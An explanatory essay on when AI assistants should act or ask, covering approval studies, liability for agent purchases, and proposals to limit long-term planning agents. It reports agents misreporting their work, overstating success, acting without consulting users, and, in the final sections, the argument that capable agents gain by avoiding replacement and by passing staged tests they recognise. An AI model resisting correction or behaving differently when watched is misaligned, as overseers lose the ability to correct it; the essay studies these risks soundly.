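- k is the cost of asking

Suppose doing nothing is worth zero, and acting brings a benefit B with probability p and a loss C otherwise. Acting is then worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, which is better than doing nothing when p is above C/(B + C).

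If the user always answers correctly, asking brings B when they want the action and avoids the loss C when they don't. Asking loses k either way, so it is worth pB − k on average, which is better than doing nothing when p is above k/B. Acting and asking bring the same benefit when the user wants the action, so the choice between them depends only on their losses. Acting loses (1 − p)C on average and asking loses k, so acting is better when (1 − p)C is less than k, which means when p is above 1 − k/C.

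The downsides of acting, asking and holding back depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on other work, so the software should require stronger evidence that the user wants help before it acts. Failing to help is worse for someone in a hurry, so weaker evidence should be enough. When an assistant works overnight, asking also delays the work.

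LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. An assistant that isn't sure how to rearrange a week could list the clashes and let the user decide which meetings to move.

### A meeting and a week

Whether an assistant should act, ask or hold back depends heavily on the job. Suppose that adding a meeting saves the user 2 minutes if they want it, that they spend 6 minutes sorting it out if they don't, and that answering a question takes them half a minute. Asking then saves more time than doing nothing if the chance that the user wants the meeting is above 0.5/2, or 25%. Acting saves more than asking if that chance is above 1 − 0.5/6, or about 92%. The assistant should therefore hold back below 25%, ask between 25% and 92%, and add the meeting above 92%. At 80%, acting saves 0.4 minutes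 on average and asking saves 1.1.

Now suppose the assistant could rearrange the user's whole week. A good plan saves an hour, but a bad one wastes 50 hours of work, perhaps because it drives away an important supplier. Reading the plan takes the user 10 minutes. The assistant should ask if the chance that the plan is right is between 17% and 99.7%. At 90%, acting without asking loses 246 minutes on average, while asking gains 44.

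The 0.997 applies to the whole plan. If the plan has ten independent moves, each must be right about 99.97% of the time, which is far above the success rates researchers have measured on long tasks.

The two answers differ mainly because a mistake about the meeting wastes 12 times as much time as a question takes, while a mistake about the week wastes 300 times as much. Developers can therefore give an assistant more freedom by reducing the time each mistake wastes, even if it makes just as many. If the user had a day to undo any change, so that a bad plan wasted only 100 minutes, the assistant could act without asking when the probability that its plan was right was above 0.9.

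C should also include harm to other people. When Andrew's agent apparently removed another customer from the gym's waiting list, the harm fell mostly on that customer, so a calculation based only on Andrew's time would have left it out.

### If the user misses bad plans

The rule so far assumes that the user never approves a bad plan. Suppose instead that they approve every good plan but catch only a fraction d of the bad ones. Asking is now worth pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)C − k, because the bad plans they miss go ahead.

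If the user catches only a tenth of bad plans for the week, asking is never the best option. Asking beats doing nothing only when the chance of success, p, is above about 0.982, but acting beats asking once p is above about 0.967, because the question prevents too little harm to justify the 10 minutes it takes. The assistant should therefore act if p is above about 0.98 and otherwise hold back. When p is 0.9, asking now loses 226 minutes on average, almost as much as acting.

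Asking can be the best option only if d is above k(B + C)/(BC). This threshold is about 17% for the week and a third for the meeting. The user has to be more careful about the meeting because there is less to gain from each question.

A weak check therefore isn't a reason to let the assistant do more. If the assistant is 90% sure of its plan for the week but the user approves plans without reading them properly, it should hold back or do a smaller part of the job.

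### What people approve

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people catch actions they didn't ask for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

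One group had to approve or reject every action, and they approved 40% of the out-of-scope ones. Not every approval was a mistake. Most of the group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. But 12 of the 34 participants also let it delete the timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

For a second group, a language model approved eight of the actions by itself and referred the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven out-of-scope actions, but participants approved these 46% of the time.

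A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions the assistant asked about. Yan concludes that people who choose "ask" are often putting off the decision. The participants may also have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

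The table uses these results to recalculate when an assistant should ask about rearranging the week.

| Share of bad plans the user catches | Ask if the chance that the plan is right is |
|---|---|
| All | 0.17 to 0.997 |
| 60%, as when participants judged every action | 0.960 to 0.994 |
| A third, as when participants had set rules | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| 10% | Never |

These figures are only a rough guide. Yan's participants had no real money or messages at stake, and a bad week-long plan may be harder to spot than an unwanted lounge pass. The third group is also not fully comparable with the others, because Yan added people to it after random assignment had ended, and its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them. But the calculation suggests that asking is much less useful than Horvitz's rule implies, even when the user catches most bad plans.

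### Approving out of habit

People who get too many requests may stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. This didn't appear in Yan's experiment, where the group that had to judge all 18 actions approved the smallest share of out-of-scope ones. But the session took only about 11 minutes, probably too short for fatigue to set in.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do. Since all these cases ended badly, they can't show how often automatic approval works well.

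Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed another 115. They found that people look harder at requests that seem risky or don't fit the task, but that trust and time pressure affect how closely they check. They warn developers not to assume that someone who keeps approving an action wants the agent to do it, because repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue. If an assistant learns from approvals when to stop asking, a user who approves 50 emails without reading them may appear happy for it to send the next one without permission.

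Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on agents gradually lose the skills they need to supervise them. They build on an older observation that operators of automated machines get less practice as the machines improve, and so are least prepared when something finally goes wrong. This is plausible, but much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it isn't clear how quickly someone who uses an assistant to manage their calendar would lose these skills. They recommend designing agents to slow users down at important moments and help them understand what is happening.

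Some products now let software decide routine approvals.

### What experienced users do

The largest study of how people supervise an agent is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It mainly covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had already completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

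Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it next stops. Anthropic thinks users gaining experience are moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is reasonable, but part of the increase in interruptions may occur because users who have turned off approval requests can stop a bad action only by interrupting, while those who approve actions one at a time can reject it when the agent asks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the study can't show whether they were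 watching.

The study also doesn't show that experience causes people to approve more. It compares users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it more from the start. Some may have taken time to find the setting.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found a similar pattern in its own data on whole sessions, with a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes.

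Anthropic also studied its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore supervise less closely on tasks where more can go wrong, though mistakes on complex tasks aren't always serious.

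Claude made most of the study's classifications, including how complex a task was and whether a person was involved. Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The results also come from one company's models and mostly from software work. Programmers can often test an agent's work before anyone relies on it, which makes automatic approval safer for them than for someone whose assistant sends messages to customers.

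### Could models handle more autonomy?

Anthropic concludes from three main pieces of evidence that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. And METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, whereas even the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes.

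The comparison with METR is the weakest of the three, and Anthropic says the figures aren't directly comparable. Time horizons measure how long tasks take humans, so an agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, in which case there would be no gap.

A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that an agent should work alone. Under Horvitz's rule, an agent with even odds of success should act without asking only if a mistake would do less harm than a success would do good, and less than twice as much harm as interrupting the user to ask. This may be true of a draft that the user can throw away, but it isn't true of the meeting in the earlier example, let alone the week.

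The longest turns grew steadily longer. Users may have trusted the agent more, as Anthropic suggests, but they may also have given it bigger jobs, or Anthropic may have improved the software around the model. Only one turn in a thousand is this long, so these turns are weak evidence about ordinary use. The staff figures are more persuasive, because success rose while people stepped in less. But an improving model would produce the same pattern even if people had always given it as much freedom as it could handle.

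Anthropic's later work suggests that any overhang is mostly in carrying out tasks. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. This could mean that people are holding Claude back from planning, perhaps with good reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that Claude's judgement in choosing goals still has large gaps.

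Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive have argued that people ask too little of AI models, according to The Decoder. All three companies make money when people use agents more, but they may still be right about some tasks. Approval requests waste time if a user approves the same harmless action hundreds of times and would never reject it. But Anthropic's study doesn't measure how many requests are like this, or compare results on similar tasks when people gave the agent more or less freedom.

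### Does the agent know when to ask?

Horvitz's rule also needs a good estimate of p. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could predict their own success on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, a second agent running on the same model examined the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

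| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |

An assistant this overconfident about the meeting would estimate the chance at 77% when it was really 22%. It would then ask the user, which would take half a minute of their time, when the true chance was low enough that it should do nothing. But Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, and with that much confidence it would have added the meeting without asking.

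Developers can partly correct for overconfidence by lowering all of a model's estimates of its chance of success. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical adjustment made GPT's average estimates match its results almost exactly. But the adjustment doesn't help the model tell good work from bad. If the model gives nearly every task the same chance of success, the assistant will treat them all the same, either asking about the safe ones or acting on the dangerous ones.

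The models were poor at telling successes from failures. Given one of each, GPT's reviewing agent rated the success higher about 58% of the time, Claude's 55% and Gemini's 51%, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before the work began were slightly better, at 62%, 64% and 53%, even though the agents had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible solution makes an agent less critical, although the sample was too small to be sure that the earlier estimates were better. In one task that ended in failure, an agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a setting. The reviewing agent raised this to 82% after seeing a neat-looking solution.

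When the reviewer was told to look for faults, it estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 45% of the failed tasks, down from 72%. This is still a high rate for an assistant that would act on such estimates without asking.

*ResearchGym* (2026) found similar overconfidence in agents doing AI research. One agent said its work was in a strong state without checking its results. Its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was trying to beat.

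These experiments used difficult technical tasks and models from around late 2025, so newer models may be better, and a task like scheduling a meeting may be easier to judge.

Anthropic's February study is more hopeful. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval (11%). Anthropic takes these findings as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

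The two results are compatible. An agent can notice that a request is complicated and ask more questions without knowing which of its answers are wrong. It also doesn't need to predict its own success to ask what the user wants. For example, an assistant told to get a late project back on schedule can ask whether the delivery date is fixed without first estimating the chance that its plan will work.

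### Approving a plan instead of each step

An assistant could show the user a whole plan and ask for approval once, so that the user can see how the changes fit together. Moving any one meeting to Wednesday may look harmless, but the full plan shows that the moves together leave no free hour that day. Approving a whole plan doesn't necessarily save time. Reading a plan for the week could take 10 minutes, as long as answering 20 separate questions at half a minute each.

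Step-by-step requests also make it hard to object to the plan itself. If a user refuses to let the assistant cancel one meeting because they don't want any meetings cancelled, the assistant may still try to cancel another. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

The disadvantage of approving a plan is that the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But an agent may have to change the plan after approval, or may carry out a step incorrectly. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reported choosing 4 July as the start of a trip when the screen showed it had selected 9 July.

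Zhou and colleagues argue that Horvitz's rule doesn't extend to long tasks, because it treats each decision separately, whereas one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. They watched eight people supervise agents. Most of them checked the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

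Zhou and colleagues used this routine to build a model that chooses when to ask to minimize the expected time. Each check takes time, but the more work the agent has done since the last check, the longer a mistake takes to find and repair. The best schedule depends on how reliable each step is and how long it takes to check or redo.

In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks along the way reduced the average time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. No group approved a plan before the agent started, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have worked as well.

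The model also assumes that users recognise a mistake when they check and that the agent can redo the work. In the earlier study, participants missed a mistake in five of 40 trials, sometimes because it wasn't clear whether the result was wrong, as when an agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport. An assistant often can't redo a consequential action, so the user has to check before it acts, even if they have already approved the plan and checking later would save time.

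## Who is responsible when an assistant's plan causes a loss?

A user who approves a plan without seeing every step may still have to pay for losses caused by the steps they didn't see. In the United States, someone who gives an assistant a card and a budget will probably bear the loss if it makes a poor purchase within that budget. Courts have decided very little about such cases. Some banks and shops already refuse to deal with outside assistants.

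### One booking and a whole trip

Suppose a user tells her assistant to book three nights at a particular Chicago hotel, at the non-refundable rate of $600. She has clearly consented to the booking, because she specified the hotel, dates, price and terms.

Now suppose she asks the assistant to organise a trip to Chicago for a friend's wedding, for no more than $1,500, and lets it pay with her saved card. It books flights and the same room at the same rate, and she never sees the hotel or its terms. The couple then postpone the wedding, and the hotel keeps the $600. She agreed to a trip and a budget, so anyone who holds her responsible for the booking has to infer that she also agreed to a room she couldn't cancel.

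That inference is difficult because the assistant made a trade-off for her. If a refundable room cost $690, the cheaper one was the better buy only if the chance of cancelling was below about 13%. She may have known that the couple had already moved the date once, but the assistant didn't know this. The same question applies to the flights and every other purchase in the plan.

If a human travel agent had booked the room, the law of agency would apply. The traveller has to honour the booking if she authorised it or led the hotel to believe she had, but an agent who exceeds his instructions may have to compensate her. An AI assistant isn't a legal person and has no money, so she would have to seek compensation from the hotel, her bank or the assistant's developer.

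### Does the contract bind the user?

The hotel doesn't have to show that she saw the terms. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or read the resulting terms.

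The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Neither law has a rule for deciding this when the program chose the hotel itself. The 1999 law's drafters were thinking of software that follows preset instructions. They foresaw that later programs might act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

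She would have a better argument if she had asked for a refundable room and the assistant had ignored her. But the hotel received an ordinary order and a valid card, and had no reason to suspect a problem. The 1999 law lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with the other side's program. Here her own program made the mistake, so she would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely releases someone from a contract if the other side couldn't have known about it.

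A claim against the developer would also be uncertain. The best-known case on a company's liability for its chatbot is Moffatt v. Air Canada. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it wrongly told him he could apply for one after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages.

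By the same reasoning, a developer might be liable if its assistant told the user that the room was refundable. In the example, though, the assistant made a choice that turned out badly without saying anything false, and Moffatt didn't address whether a company owes its customers good choices. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. Developers can also use their terms to put the risk on the customer. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Robinhood, a US broker, does this with its accounts for AI agents, although it also keeps the agent's funds separate, sets limits and provides an emergency off switch.

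### Can she get the money back from her bank?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and bank transfers in the United States. Consumers who report an unauthorised payment quickly usually lose no more than $50. But a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave her card or login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

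Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* concludes that people who give an agent their login are highly unlikely to recover money it misuses. The same is probably true of the hotel payment. A credit card wouldn't help much, because a charge is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the user gave the assistant her card for this trip.

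The answer is less clear if hostile text on a web page got the assistant to pay a thief. Under the official commentary on the debit-card rules, a payment is unauthorised if a thief made it with access details obtained by fraud. Here the assistant used the details, and the thief never had them. The exception for people who were given access was also written with human helpers in mind, and no court appears to have decided whether it covers software.

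### What a payment record proves

Payment companies are trying to create better evidence of what users authorise. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. If the user is present, she signs a record of the exact purchase, including the hotel and the price. If she is away, she signs limits in advance, such as a Chicago hotel for three given nights at no more than $650, and the assistant can buy anything within those limits. The card network and card issuer also receive a record that an AI agent took part.

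A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the user's key approved this text and that nobody has changed it since. The hotel or the bank can check whether the purchase was within the limits. The $600 room was within them, because they didn't mention refunds. The record would therefore be good evidence that the user authorised the spending, but it wouldn't show that she accepted the risk of losing the money.

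It also wouldn't show that she had read the text, that the assistant had turned her request into the right limits, or that the hotel had described the room honestly. If the assistant had proposed bad terms because of a deceptive web page, her signature on them would be just as valid. European payment law already addresses part of this problem. When a customer denies authorising a payment, a record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it.

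Signing each purchase will become impractical if agents buy many small things. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* describes how Mastercard is preparing for agents to send each other very small payments in very high volumes. A user's signed limits may then be the only evidence of her consent, so anything they leave out will matter more.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

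The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, notice problems, avoid trusting them out of habit, override their output and stop them. This category covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and certain uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. An assistant that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but one that books a hotel wouldn't.

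The duty also doesn't apply yet. The EU has postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even then, the Act won't generally require a person to approve every action.

Other EU rules wouldn't do much for a European user with the same hotel booking. Under a revised directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, software makers can be liable for defects even if they weren't negligent, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data. Consumers usually have 14 days to cancel an online purchase, but that right doesn't cover hotel bookings for fixed dates.

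The AI Act's oversight duty is unlikely to be the reason some assistants have reached Europe late. Pro users in the EU and the UK had to wait for dots, but Search Engine Journal reports that Business Premium customers could use them at launch in every region where ChatGPT was available. OpenAI's launch material, as the journal describes it, gave no reason for the difference. A rule against autonomous assistants probably wouldn't have exempted businesses, and the AI Act isn't UK law.

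When Apple held back an earlier set of AI features in the EU in June 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open some of their functions to rivals. Apple said that complying could weaken privacy and security. That complaint concerned competitors' access, not how far an assistant may act alone. It may not explain why Siri AI was missing from iPhones in the EU at launch in 2026.

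### Banks that refuse the assistant

A user's consent doesn't oblige anyone else to deal with her assistant. If it had logged in to her bank to transfer savings for the trip, the bank might have blocked it. Axios first reported on 22 October that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). Most banks require customers to log in themselves, and many can't tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions.

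Mills also reported that some agents appeared to act independently of their users. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. In *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills told CBS News that the agents were largely doing what customers had asked, without the bank's permission. One exception was an agent that called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

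Liability is one of the reasons banks give for restricting AI agents' access to accounts. Bank of America said it would limit agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. Officials also think the law may need clarifying. The banks also have a commercial motive. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and assistants could move that money to accounts that pay it. Paying 3% to keep the deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

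Many banks are settling on read-only access, which lets an assistant check balances but not move money. The broker Charles Schwab is developing read-only connections while blocking Meta's Muse and other agents that log in as customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. With read-only access, the user planning her trip could still ask her assistant whether she could afford it.

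### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to keep agents out of its shop. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon won a temporary ban in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August.

The main question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever does so without authorisation. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the assistant was a tool and that the user was accessing Amazon. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit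 Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, they also worried that a broader reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

The court didn't decide whether the same reasoning applies to contracts. If it does, the Chicago booking would be the user's own act. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the judges ruled only on access under the anti-hacking law and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as a civil wrong.

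Amazon has since relied more on contract law. In September it blocked Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant, and told customers that using an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's objections that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which suggests it is protecting its sales methods as well as its customers.

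Amazon also amended its complaint against Perplexity, accusing the company of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) covers the latest ruling, reported on 1 December. A federal judge narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, which Amazon still has to prove.

### How much of the caution is legal?

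Legal exposure explains the limits on moving money better than the limits on planning. Bank of America has tied its restrictions to unsettled questions about liability, so a more capable assistant wouldn't be enough to lift them. Banks also limit assistants' ability to move money because they worry about security and deposits.

The case is weaker for developers. Under current US rules, the user would probably bear most of the loss from the Chicago hotel, so the developer's legal risk from that kind of claim looks modest. Developers could still face lawsuits over larger losses, or action from regulators. But even without that risk, they would have reason to require approval for purchases, because agents make mistakes and hostile text can manipulate them. Apple cited quality, not liability, when it postponed the new Siri.

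These laws all leave an assistant free to compare hotels, choose one and draft the whole trip. The legal difficulty begins when it books the room. Clearer liability rules could therefore persuade banks and shops to let assistants complete more transactions, but they wouldn't help an assistant work out that this user needed a refundable room.

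## Why might a more capable planner need tighter limits?

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that agents need tighter limits if they can plan over long periods far better than people do, and that governments should stop developers from building the most capable ones. Developers, banks and shops limit assistants partly because assistants make mistakes, and better planning might weaken that reason. The paper is about future systems, but it matters for assistants because the danger it describes comes from skill at long plans, which an assistant would also need to rescue a late project.

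### Why avoiding correction could pay

Cohen and colleagues start from reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose actions that bring it more of a numerical reward. Because people can withhold that reward, some of the best plans for an agent good enough at finding high-reward plans would stop people from withholding it.

An agent that plans further ahead can have much more to gain from preventing its own replacement. Suppose an agent earns one point for each day it keeps running and has a 1% chance of being replaced by its owners each day. Over a week, it would earn an average of about 6.7 of the seven possible points, so preventing replacement would gain it about 0.3 of a point. Over a year, it would earn an average of only about 96 of 365 points, so preventing replacement would gain it nearly 270. If preventing replacement meant giving up five points, it would be worthwhile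 for an agent that plans a year ahead but not for one that plans a week ahead.

Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to all long-term planning agents, whether or not they learn from rewards. Their article defines these agents as algorithms designed to prefer one plan over another if they expect it to do more for a given goal over a long period, according to the Center for AI Policy podcast, which interviewed Cohen in September 2024. Most goals are easier to reach if nobody interferes. For example, an agent meant to keep a project on schedule all year will do worse if its owner turns it off in March.

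An agent's reason to avoid correction is harmful only if the agent is also able to avoid it, so the argument applies only to very capable agents. Cohen thinks that harmless agents of this kind could exist in theory, but that nobody knows how to build them.

The least certain step in the argument is that the agent would care about the reward itself. Cohen acknowledges that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they wanted, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He expects advanced reinforcement learners to differ from people, because an agent that considers every possible route to reward should collect more of it. This is plausible for an agent trained to be nearly perfect at getting reward, but less clear for one that training has only improved.

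### Why a test may not reveal the problem

Testing whether an agent would escape human control requires giving it an opportunity to do so. A real opportunity is dangerous because the agent might succeed, and a fake one works only if the agent doesn't recognise it, since an agent that does has a reason to behave well until its developers release it. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, presents this dilemma as central to the case for acting before problems arise.

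Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new agent is dangerous, and that a safe agent always passes their test. If the test catches 90% of dangerous agents, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 10% of them, because most recognise that they are being tested, a pass lowers the chance to about 9%. The developers may not know which situation they are in, because the dangerous agents that would reveal the test's weakness are the ones that pass it.

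Cohen told the podcast that years of good results with weaker agents wouldn't show that the method works on stronger ones, because it could stop working as soon as an agent saw through it. This is a strong objection to relying on staged tests alone, but a weaker one to safeguards that don't depend on the agent's good behaviour, such as withholding the tools it would need to do harm.

### Where a ban would draw the line

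Cohen and colleagues would bar developers from building "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen said on a podcast that governments should relax the rules as the science improves. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he doesn't expect them to far exceed human ability. He also accepted that a ban would stop some harmless systems.

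The hard part is deciding which agents are capable enough to ban. Cohen suggested listing dangerous abilities and estimating the resources an agent would need to acquire them, using training computation as one rough measure. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that a limit on training computation would miss much of newer agents' reasoning ability, which comes from computation they do while working on a problem.

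Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. If experience showed that sequences of up to 99 actions carried very little risk, regulators could allow 100, and raise the limit further as evidence built up. He assumes that single actions are harmless because developers can remove the harmful ones in advance. But an assistant can send a letter of resignation or pay for a non-refundable room in a few actions, while a harmless task like filling in a long form takes many. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling a system's agency directly, separately from its intelligence.

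### A case that doesn't need superhuman agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) base their argument on the risks of existing systems. The four researchers, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed agent products and research and sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety.

Mitchell and colleagues rank software by how much the model controls. At the bottom, a model produces text without affecting what the program does next. Further up, it chooses tools and decides whether to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. They conclude that risks to people grow as control passes to the system. They oppose building agents that can write and run code beyond limits set in advance, because that code might override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which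 people keep some control.

Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared the warning systems and found the mistake. This is a good argument for having a person check before an irreversible decision, but the computers had made an ordinary error and weren't carrying out a long plan.

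Mitchell and colleagues reason about what could go wrong at each level but don't measure how often it does. Their levels also reflect how the software works more than what is at stake. An agent can book the wrong hotel without writing any new code, and one that writes and runs a small program to sort dates may do no harm. A dot, which needs approval for purchases and permanent deletions, would probably count as semi-autonomous, so their conclusion is compatible with letting assistants plan a good deal.

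### Shorter plans and advisers that don't act

Some researchers would rather change how agents work than ban them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers could narrow an agent's knowledge, restrict its actions or limit how far ahead it can plan. Cohen had earlier designed an agent that talks to one person in a sealed room and gets no reward for anything that happens after the door opens. It would have no reason to influence the outside world, but he told the podcast that it also couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency. An assistant that negotiates with a supplier by email needs that kind of interaction.

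Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead training looks for rewards without limiting how far ahead the agent can plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow from it:

credit for an action = reward now + expected later rewards

This can teach an agent to take an early step whose only purpose is to make later scoring easier. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be:

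credit for an action = reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer gives this approval without seeing how the action turns out.

Suppose an agent working on the late project first writes the milestones and later earns reward for meeting them. Clear milestones bring 5 points now and 5 later. Vague ones bring 4 now and 10 later, because almost any result will meet them. Ordinary training therefore favours vague milestones, by 14 points to 10. Under MONA, the overseer's approval of the milestones replaces the later reward. An overseer might give the clear milestones 5 points of approval and the vague ones 2, so the clear ones win by 10 to 6. The overseer can mark vague milestones down because they don't look very useful, without having to detect a trick.

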